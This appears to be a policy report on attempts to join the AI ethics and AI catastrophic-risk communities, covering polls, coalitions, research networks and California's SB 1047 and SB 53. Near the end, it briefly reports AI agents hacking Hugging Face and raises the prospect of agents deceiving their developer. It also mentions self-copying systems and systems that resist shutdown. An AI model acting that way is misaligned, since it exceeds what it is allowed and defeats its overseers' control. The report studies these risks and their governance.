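This design almost guarantees a large margin. Statement A combines at least six popular ideas, so a respondent who cared only about protecting children had to accept the rest as well. Someone who wanted both strong privacy rights and fast progress had no statement to choose. Neither description mentioned a drawback of regulation that might make supporters hesitate, such as slower medical research. Like other polls, this one shows that voters dislike the idea of unrestrained AI companies, but it doesn't measure how much they would give up to restrain them.

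The pollsters also asked about single principles, which gave more useful answers. Sixty-nine percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, and 9 percent disagreed. But people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when a pollster reads them one at a time, and respondents did not have to rank the principles. When the Seismic Foundation, a marketing group that works on AI safety, looked at how people rank their worries, existential risk came last, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

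The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 3.1, so after weighting by age, education, past vote and performance on attention checks, the poll was about as precise as a random sample of 435 people. The margin is too small to cast doubt on an 80 to 10 result, but it matters more for comparisons between principles, most of which scored between 69 and 85 percent. None of the published results concerned discrimination, so the poll doesn't indicate whether adding the subject would have reduced public support for the Declaration.

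### The alliance with Steve Bannon

Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now host of the podcast *War Room*, drew the most attention of any endorser. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for the show, was in New Orleans. He had helped start Humans First, a campaign group that also signed the Declaration and held town halls around the country that spring.

A reporter for Spitfire News attended the Manhattan event and left worried about what alliances like this would produce. Humans First was supporting a Florida bill that would require children to get a parent's permission before opening an account with a companion chatbot. To enforce such a rule, companies may have to check everyone's age, which can mean collecting identity documents from adults too. The campaign was asking the audience to support a law that might increase mass surveillance, although nearly everyone there raised a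 hand when asked if such surveillance concerned them.

The reporter's other objection was that the left would have little say in how child-safety laws are enforced. Conservatives may need Democratic votes to pass these laws, but the Trump administration would enforce the federal ones, and governors such as Florida's Ron DeSantis would enforce many of the others. The Future of Life Institute had already begun working with DeSantis by then. Five days after publishing the Declaration, it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counselors and collect reports of harm from AI companions. The partnership addresses a present harm, but it relies on the kind of official the critics distrust.

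Allen dismissed the concern about age checks when the reporter put it to him. Other defenders relied on the size of the alliance. Weingarten told Nguyen that teachers could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by themselves, but that lawmakers would be nervous if the unions arrived with religious groups and some allies from the other party. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders on the same side. (Sanders was not on the April list.)

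Weingarten is probably right about lawmakers, but her argument is about passing laws and doesn't address a complaint about enforcing them. Javorsky gave a different defense, telling Nguyen that participants kept repeating that they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got AI wrong. This argument is familiar and unwelcome to people who work on police surveillance or racial bias, because accepting it would mean treating their own subject as one of the "other issues" and waiting.

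Humans First was planned as a joint project of left and right, but a month after a New York meeting in March, it became a group of "grassroots conservatives" led by Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the January 6 rally in 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the original plan was a great idea in theory, but that the two sides had different vocabularies and worked in completely different ways.

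The group also had critics on the right. Humans First had grown out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called the recruitment of Allen and the New Orleans meeting part of an effort by effective altruists to infiltrate the conservative movement. Kremer replied that the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had given the center nothing for several years and that Humans First was independent before she joined.

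Her rebranded group continued to work on issues beyond child safety, and the alliance was producing some results, at least on catastrophic risk. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. This request is close to the Declaration's principle on independent oversight, and a Democratic president or a civil rights group could never have persuaded these signatories to make it.

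### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

A more permanent organization followed on September 15, 2026, when more than 50 groups announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition in Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). It has its own executives and several programs, so despite its name it is closer to a convening body than to a coalition with one aim. Its chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, had endorsed the Declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute. Its co-founders also include Frank McCourt, the businessman who started Project Liberty, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

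Five organizations sit on the steering committee: those two, the Montreal research institute Mila, the consultancy Ergo Impact and the Omidyar Network. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, was one of the ten funders behind the 2023 pledge for public-interest AI work, which was mostly for the kind of project the ethics side does. So a major funder of the ethics side now helps set priorities with the best-known campaigner on catastrophic risk, though the two sides had rarely shared control of anything before.

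The Pro-Human AI Coalition lists five areas of work: coordinating policy, designing an alternative set of AI technologies, cooperating with countries other than the United States and China, testing campaign messages, and creating demand for better products. Members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, AI Safety Asia, the Atlantic Council, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a human rights group that also signed the Declaration.

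The technology project could force the members into critical bridging. They want to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", and engineers can't stay vague for long about how those goals relate. If a developer lets anyone download a powerful model, small companies can compete and outsiders can look for bias. But the developer can't recall the model if somebody removes its safeguards and uses it to plan a biological attack. Members will have to decide how capable a model can be before releasing it openly becomes too dangerous, and some will dislike the answer. Members can avoid such choices for much longer in the policy and messaging programs, which may well turn into compartmentalized coexistence.

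### The Partnership on AI

The Future of Life Institute kept companies out of its New Orleans meeting, whereas the Partnership on AI was founded by companies. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft started it in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterward. The companies paid for much of its work, with additional money from foundations, and invited nonprofits and universities to join. It now has more than 100 member organizations. In 2017 the companies balanced their own seats on the board with outsiders, including Carol Rose, a civil liberties lawyer at the ACLU, and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and later the head of Anthropic.

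The Partnership's best early work was a report on risk assessment programs in American courts, the subject that would later bring Revanur into politics. Its staff published the report in April 2019, about a year and a half before Californians voted on Proposition 25. They set out ten requirements on matters such as accuracy, bias and transparency, and the programs mostly failed to meet them. Most of the experts they consulted thought that courts should not use the programs to detain anyone without an individual hearing. The staff also recorded that members disagreed about whether better programs could ever be acceptable. They took care to bring technical researchers and civil rights advocates together, but only on the ethics agenda.

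In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI. Its leaders wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that they had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes or make them consult outside groups systematically. Access Now had come to favor a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because some of its funders have sold such systems.

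The Partnership published voluntary guidance on releasing powerful models in 2023. It covers both dangerous capabilities and harms to society, and recommends more precautions as a model becomes more capable or more openly available. This puts both agendas into one practical document, which the Declaration does not attempt in any detail. The companies helped write the guidance and know how to follow it, but face no penalty for ignoring it. Javorsky avoided Access Now's problem by excluding the companies, but this meant that nobody present could carry out what her guests asked for.

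### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose first president was Stuart Russell, is a meeting place for researchers. It held its first conference in February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, just before a summit of governments on AI in the same city. The organizers issued a call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. A second conference followed a year later at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. People join as individuals, so their membership doesn't commit their employers to anything.

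The two adjectives in the association's name were chosen to appeal to both fields, but a conference can cover both without getting anyone to combine them. A researcher can present a paper on fairness in the morning and leave before the afternoon session on loss of control. The association's main advantage is that it can review papers, because researchers are more likely to write papers that bridge the two fields if they know of a conference for them. If it accepts mostly separate papers from each field, the fields will share a conference but remain separate.

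### The Future Society and the call for red lines

The Future Society is a nonprofit that has worked on AI governance since 2014, mainly in Europe and the United States. Before the 2025 Paris summit, it helped consult thousands of members of the public and more than 200 expert organizations about what governments should do. That September, it joined the French Center for AI Safety and Russell's center at Berkeley in launching the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. The French center later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

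More than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations signed at the start. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning things that AI systems must never do or be used to do, and to enforce the agreement. The dangers they listed include engineered pandemics as well as disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed. The organizers kept the text very short, and it does not specify the red lines.

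The organizers gave examples separately. Some address catastrophic risk, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission. Others would prohibit mass surveillance and systems that pass themselves off as human. Surveillance is more prominent here than in the Declaration, perhaps because the organizers did not need a text that an American conservative campaign could use.

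The short text allowed a Nobel laureate in economics and an AI company's security chief to sign without agreeing on which red line should take priority. It also left the hardest work to governments, whose diplomats would have to define mass surveillance in a way that states with large surveillance programs would accept, and find a way to inspect private laboratories for self-copying systems. In the week of the launch, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

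## Researchers who work in both fields

Organizations that bring the two sides together depend on people both will listen to, and few researchers have that standing. Only 59 of the roughly 3,500 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared did any critical bridging. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller instead measured the divide by who writes papers with whom.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences covered machine learning and language processing in general, and three specialized in AI ethics or the security of AI systems. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to discard those whose main subject was neither field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

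The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper that matched only safety keywords was "pure safety", one that matched only ethics keywords was "pure ethics", and any other was "mixed". Fewer than 10 percent were mixed, and the rest split almost evenly between the two fields. Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers. The co-author network included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

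The main measure was *homophily*, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, measured here as the share of collaborations that stay within one field. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla study ethics, while Dev and Emma study safety. The three ethics researchers have all written with one another, which makes three links. Dev has written with Emma and Carla, which adds two more. Four of the five links stay within a field, so homophily is 80 percent. If Carla leaves, only the links between Ana and Ben and between Dev and Emma remain, and homophily rises to 100 percent.

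Among the real researchers it was 83.1 percent, and it rose to 89.7 percent when Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5 percent of authors, about 230 people, accounted for 88.1 percent of the chains. Their abstract attributes more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields to 5 percent of papers, but the figures in their table are for authors.

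| Best-connected authors removed | Collaborations within one field | Chains through the top 5% of authors | Same chains with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

Roytburg and Miller reassigned the field labels at random for the table's last column, without changing who had written with whom. The top 5 percent were still on 86.4 percent of the chains, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. In many co-author networks, a few prolific people connect nearly everyone else. Roytburg and Miller write that the real connections collapse much faster than the randomized ones when these people are removed, but the table shows about the same decline in both.

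Co-authorship also links the two fields. Through chains of up to five steps, ethics researchers could reach a slightly larger share of safety researchers than of one another. These chains connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics and 23.6 percent of pairs within safety.

### The mixed half

Roytburg and Miller labeled 51 percent of the authors in their network as mixed, yet more than four in five collaborations stay within one field. This is odd if half of these researchers already publish on both subjects.

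Homophily was 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, both lower than the overall 83.1 percent. The same happens in the five-person example, where ethics keeps three of its four links inside the field (75 percent) and safety keeps one of its two (50 percent), yet the total is 80 percent. This is because the link between Carla and Dev counts against both fields but only once in the total. The published field percentages combine in the same way to give exactly 83.1 percent, but only if there are two groups. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each one to the nearer field, but they don't explain which. If they left them out, the 83.1 percent covers only people whose papers never matched the other field's keywords, and excludes the people most likely to connect the two.

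Researchers can also get the mixed label too easily. One paper on each subject is enough, and so is a single paper containing keywords from both lists. The safety list includes "explainability" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency" and "misinformation". Someone who reports that a fairness method passed validation may therefore count as partly a safety researcher. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers, the safety list matched 41 percent of the papers it should have excluded, and the ethics list matched 56 percent of those it should have excluded. Gemini then removed many irrelevant papers, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two human checkers, but the keywords still determined each remaining paper's field.

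Most plausibly, many researchers touch on both subjects but few combine them, which would also fit the 59 bridging papers. Neither count covers advice to officials or reports for governments, which make up much of the work of some of the best-known researchers who connect the two fields.

### Concepts for both fields

Jess Whittlestone, a British policy researcher, tried to change how the two fields describe their disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that people used those two labels for at least four separate choices:

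- **Capabilities:** whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects or those much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to work on well-understood problems or speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to work on problems of every size or only on very large ones.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a researcher's work can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. Facial recognition, for example, is a current capability, but it could permanently change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone described most of their own work as concerned with the lasting effects of fairly ordinary systems, and thought the simple division into near-term and long-term had led others to neglect this area.

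Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels cause misunderstandings. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which most experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the problem now.

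Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper was well received on the ethics side. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, agreed that the division was artificial and made it harder for each community to find the other's relevant work. This was a good sign, since Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. But people kept using the labels, and Bristow and colleagues were still making much the same case in 2023. Even with clearer terms, a funder with one grant to give still has to choose, and Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that a preference for more extreme problems conflicts to some extent with a preference for more certain ones.

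Whittlestone later applied this approach in her work with the UK government. In 2023 TIME profiled her as head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. She spent much of her time advising officials and had encouraged them to involve AI ethics experts in the AI summit planned for that autumn. She told the magazine that she almost worried that the focus on extreme risks had "gone too far", while inequality, disinformation and concentrated power got too little attention. By the time the summit met, more than 100 unions and civil society groups had signed an open letter complaining that it marginalized the people AI affects most.

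Atoosa Kasirzadeh's best-known concept connecting AI ethics and catastrophic risk is accumulative risk, the idea that present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. Other philosophers have begun to use it. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh relies on it to criticize a model of how humanity might survive advanced AI, because the model leaves out slow routes to disaster.

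Kasirzadeh has also tried to broaden what people mean by AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the dangers those papers addressed into eight types. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", such as a program that misclassifies blurred or unusual images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior, which includes whether a system would let people correct it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued that equating safety with existential risk shuts out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and could make people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist useful safety measures.

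The selection of papers partly explains this result. The search used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brought in a lot of ordinary engineering. It mostly excluded preprints and left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. A catastrophic-risk advocate could reasonably object that a program that misclassifies a blurred photograph has little in common with a system that resists shutdown, although both are described as "safety" problems.

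Someone on the ethics side might instead object that Kasirzadeh signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lists Google DeepMind among her employers. Neither fact makes her arguments wrong, but people who think AI companies already have too much influence over research may trust her less as a go-between.

### Texts for governments

The sociologist Alondra Nelson comes from the ethics side. As acting head of the White House science office, she led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in 2022. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), a conversation with Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she described how her team wrote the Blueprint. They began with an article in Wired that gave readers an email address for comments. For most of a year, each team member also kept two hours free every Tuesday to talk to anyone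 who asked. Those who came included rabbis, high school students, academics and companies.

The Blueprint says that AI systems should be safe and effective. It also says that people should know when a system helps make an important decision about them, and should have some recourse if the decision is wrong. "Safe" here covers ordinary failures as well as disasters, which is close to the meaning Kasirzadeh wants. But the text was not binding, did not deal with loss of control, and appeared about two months before ChatGPT. Nelson herself says it contained nothing new to people in AI policy. She thinks it mattered because the White House said these things in plain language, and because schools still teach it under a different administration.

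Nelson has since tried to widen the meaning of alignment, a central term in safety research. She uses "thin" for the usual technical version, which means checking that a system gives reliable answers to a range of expected inputs. She points out that companion chatbots may have passed such checks, and some young people have still harmed themselves after long conversations with them. Under "thick" alignment, developers would ask much earlier how people are likely to use a product, and would involve social scientists and the public in answering. She borrows the word "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who used "thick description" for accounts of behavior that include its social meaning.

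Nelson's model is the program on ethical, legal and social questions that accompanied the Human Genome Project. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of human embryos, researchers around the world condemned him almost immediately. Nelson credits the years of discussion beforehand, though she acknowledges that it did not stop him. That is a serious limitation for someone whose main fear is loss of control, because condemnation would be useless if nobody could undo the damage. Engineers may also make the scoping argument against her, since she has described the conversation she wants more fully than any test an AI model would have to pass.

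Nelson thinks that scientists who released powerful products and then told the public that everyone might die have damaged trust in AI. But the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, lists her as an author, along with the algorithmic auditor Deborah Raji, Russell, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a reply to the 2023 extinction statement.

Yoshua Bengio chaired that report. He recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he once thought AI would turn out well with a few adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he had expected superhuman AI to take 20 to 100 years and now expected it to take 5 to 20.

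Bengio kept his earlier concerns. In the FAQ, he cited books on racial and economic inequality in technology and proposed a single regulatory framework for all the harms of AI, with human rights at its center. He also counted severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic, even if nobody dies. He admitted that he was "not an ethics expert", and most of the questions he then answered were about superhuman machines.

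The 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report show how hard it is to cover both agendas in one text. Roytburg and Miller criticize the 2025 edition for largely neglecting bias and fairness. This is too harsh, because that edition had a section on bias and others on privacy and jobs. But the next edition moved in the direction they complained about. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which was backed by 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, is limited to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves the broader social effects mainly to others.

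The best-known shared text on AI risk now covers less of the ethics agenda, for the sensible reason that policymakers most need help where the evidence is thinnest. Catastrophic-risk campaigners don't get everything they want from it either, because the reports summarize evidence without recommending policies, which rules out calling for a halt to frontier development.

### Russell's association and its critics

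Stuart Russell is best known for warning about loss of control, but he has long used present-day examples to explain the danger. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that social media algorithms designed to maximize clicks learn to make users more predictable, a small case of a machine pursuing the wrong goal. Many ethics researchers would answer that companies chose that goal because it made money. Russell has also worked on regulation, and Roytburg and Miller used a paper he co-wrote on the subject as a source for their ethics keywords.

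He has helped bridge the fields mainly by serving as the first president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Most of the participants in a study of why AI researchers so rarely study people came from the association's 2026 conference. For that study, *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17. It was about interviews, experiments and other research with human subjects, so its findings are only indirect evidence about bridging the fields. But such research is more common in AI ethics, and a safety researcher who wants to know how chatbots affect people will probably need it.

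Some interviewees were disappointed with the conference. One governance researcher thought it still leaned toward safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another participant said the attempts to bridge the two fields had been superficial and "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their own paper for the association's community, noticed that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

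Researchers in the survey rated how much various obstacles had affected their research, from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect). Lack of time had the highest average score, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding (2.3), participants (1.8) and collaborators (1.7). One researcher estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, but another had to abandon a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant.

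Methods were another obstacle. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less, and valued human research less, than researchers who study AI in its social setting. Some found qualitative evidence easy to manipulate or human data too messy. Others saw gaps in their own work. One admitted that the hardest part was defining a bad output, and that their own research had assumed somebody else had already done it.

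Damage to careers scored only 0.9 on average, but it was severe for a few people, especially junior researchers. One student, whose adviser wanted only better benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies because colleagues might dismiss them as work for women.

The participants were unusually open to other fields. Seventy-seven of the 93 identified with more than one research area, and most had joined the survey through a conference meant to bring different fields together. Researchers with no interest in the other field probably stayed away from both the conference and the survey, so Bo and colleagues may well have underestimated the resistance.

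### Depending on a few people

The same people keep appearing in this work. Prunkl co-wrote the 2020 paper with Whittlestone, and also co-wrote the 2026 international report and Swoboda and colleagues' analysis of arguments against existential risk. Besides his role in the association, Russell took part in the debate with Etzioni and leads an academic center that helped launch the call for red lines. Working with familiar people saves time, because both sides already know roughly what these people think and whether they keep confidences.

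But a link between the fields that depends on one person can disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, such as illness, a new job or an election. Nelson, for example, worked in the Biden administration for only a little over two years. A quarrel can also end the link, since a go-between who loses one side's trust is of little use to the other. Having so few go-betweens also limits the views each side hears. If organizers always invite Nelson or Narayanan to speak for AI ethics, safety researchers may take their views for those of the whole field, including people who would have refused the invitation.

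Individuals have freedoms that organizations lack. Whittlestone could publicly ask whether attention to extreme risks had gone too far while working for a think tank founded to reduce them. The think tank would have found that harder to say in its own name. Kasirzadeh could sign the extinction statement without asking a board or losing members, and later publish criticism of the way people link safety with extinction. A tenured professor can also annoy both sides for years with little risk to their job.

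An organization that works in both fields may lose a grant and have to lay someone off, but unlike a lone researcher, it can sponsor a bill, assign staff to each agenda and promise an ally that it will oppose a weakened version of a law. It can also hire a replacement when the person who knows the other side leaves. Small groups benefit less from these advantages. Encode took up catastrophic risk largely because Sneha Revanur changed her mind, and its staff in 2025 was so small that it could have lost most of its contacts on one side if one person had resigned.

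## Sponsoring state laws on frontier AI

Sponsoring a bill gives a small group more influence in California than in most other states. The legislator who introduces a bill is its author, but outside sponsors often do much of the work. In KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, lobbyists and legislative staff described sponsors who draft the text, write talking points, testify at hearings and lobby other members for votes.

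A sponsor can't make a legislator carry its bill, and the legislature's own lawyers write the final wording, as California Globe pointed out. But few legislators know much about training AI models, and they have to negotiate technical language with companies that know a great deal. Sneha Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode was "in the room" for many of the negotiations over its two California bills on frontier models. She thinks advocates in other states rarely get that access.

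*Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger, 2022) found that 40 percent of the bills introduced in California between 1993 and 2014, and more than 60 percent of those that became law, listed an outside sponsor. Sponsored bills were more likely to pass than otherwise similar bills. Sponsorship may not be the cause, because groups can choose bills that already have good prospects. Sponsorship records are also incomplete, since legislators don't have to name sponsors. KQED found a named sponsor for only 15 percent of bills in 2013–14, down from 39 percent in a newspaper's count for 2007–08. An industry group can therefore shape a bill without appearing in any public document, whereas Encode put its name on both of its bills.

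### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had the idea for the first bill, SB 1047. He became interested in catastrophic risk by talking to people in the city who worried about it, published an outline, and looked for groups that could turn it into detailed legislation. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave this account in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. The fund sponsored the bill along with Encode and Economic Security California Action.

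The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. No existing model was that large. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), developers of such models would have had to:

- protect a model from theft and be able to shut down every copy they controlled;
- follow a written plan for preventing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack;
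- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire outside auditors to check their compliance;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Under SB 1047, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offense. Even for the cheapest model the bill covered, the penalty for a first offense could have reached about $10 million. The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute and would have protected employees who reported violations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) that she had helped add the whistleblower protections because people inside the companies felt muzzled by nondisclosure agreements.

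Encode helped find supporters well outside AI safety. Revanur said it worked hard to recruit unions and Hollywood actors and coordinate their letters. The Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes the sponsors' final list of supporters, which included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU, the state labor federation, the National Organization for Women and more than 180 artists. The actor Mark Hamill and the director J.J. Abrams signed a letter to the governor, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

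Fortune (2024) connected the actors' support for SB 1047 to SAG-AFTRA's successful lobbying for protection from AI copies of its members' work. The actors' main complaint about AI was an ethics issue, but they used some of their fame and goodwill to support a bill about weapons and loss of control. The bill would not have stopped a studio from cloning anyone's voice.

### The open-source objection and the veto

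Other groups that work on present harms opposed the bill or wanted major changes. In August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they shared his goals but feared the bill would harm open-source AI, models that anyone can download and modify. Hugging Face employed Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, as its chief ethics scientist. When the bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom, Mozilla asked him in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) to pursue alternatives that addressed "concrete AI risks", a phrase that suggests the argument that catastrophic risks distract from present harms.

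The groups worried that a developer could be held responsible for harm done with a modified version of its model. If Meta released a powerful model with a safeguard against helping to attack power grids, and a stranger cheaply removed the safeguard and used the model to black out a city, a court applying SB 1047 could have asked whether Meta had taken "reasonable care" to prevent this. A company that feared losing such a case might stop releasing its best models, and the researchers and small firms that build on them would lose access.

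Calvin accepted that people could raise this objection in good faith. He replied that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and that a company shouldn't escape all responsibility for a catastrophe it could foresee. Even without that shutdown requirement, a developer that can't shut down or repair downloaded copies has to get its safeguards right before release. Groups that value open models, including many that check them for bias, reasonably feared that companies would decide not to risk releasing them.

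Wiener softened the bill on August 15. He removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a penalty for perjury. Anthropic had questioned whether California could run such a regulator well, and the state also had a large budget deficit. The European Audiovisual Observatory gives the votes:

| Vote on SB 1047 | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 21, 2024 | 32 | 1 |
| Assembly, August 28 | 48 | 16 |
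| Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 |

Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine, even though the bill had become milder. By then Google, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi had come out against it, and OpenAI urged the governor not to sign it. Calvin thought many opponents cared less about the bill's text than about stopping regulation of AI models before other states copied it.

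Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size and ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. AI ethics advocates make a similar complaint about rules based on capability, which would not cover a program like COMPAS. Newsom also worried about slowing innovation, which may have mattered more to him, since a year later he signed another bill that regulated models by size.

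### How SB 53 grew

After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts to study frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had written against SB 1047, co-led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. While the group worked, Wiener introduced SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored the new bill. The Secure AI Project, a policy group co-founded by Thomas Woodside, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. Calvin had moved to Encode, so he worked on both bills.

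In April 2025 the new bill contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The sponsors told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that AI employees needed special protection because ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers reports of illegal acts. In an industry with few rules, an engineer might see a company do something very dangerous but legal. The committee received no letters of opposition, and the full Senate later passed the bill 37–0.

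This vote is weaker evidence of support for frontier AI rules than it appears, because senators had not yet seen most of those rules. The governor's experts published their report on June 17, recommending more transparency about risks, incident reporting and independent evaluation. On July 9 Wiener announced that he would expand the bill to require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. In the group's press release on the change (Encode AI, 2025), Calvin said the bill built on the experts' insights and on voluntary commitments the companies had already made.

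The timing helped the sponsors, whether or not they planned it. By the time the bill became controversial, it had passed one house, and the sponsors could cite the governor's own experts in support of it.

Bauer-Kahan's committee then strengthened SB 53 again. Its July analysis (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes amendments that would require annual outside audits from 2030, giving new auditing firms time to develop. Developers would also have to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, though the bill would not require them to have that ability. The committee approved the bill 10–0.

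### What the sponsors gave up

The bill changed a great deal in the last weeks of the session, while Encode was also dealing with OpenAI's subpoenas. The committee's September analysis lists the concessions that Wiener had made to reduce opposition. The main ones were:

| Provision | After the July hearing | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
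| Revenue at which a developer has the fullest duties | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Reporting the theft of a model | Always | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published, with redactions | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious risks |

The change to incident reporting could matter a great deal, because the public would benefit most from a warning about a stolen frontier model before anyone gets hurt. The July text would have required the developer to report the theft to the state within 15 days, but the final text requires a report only if the theft injures someone.

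OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, with no reported injuries. Such a hack would probably count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The bill's July 2025 draft might have covered the hack, because it included a loss of control that damaged property as well as one that hurt people.

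The lower penalty of $1 million is also small for the companies involved, at 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. Under SB 1047, the maximum would have risen with the size of the model, so a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation.

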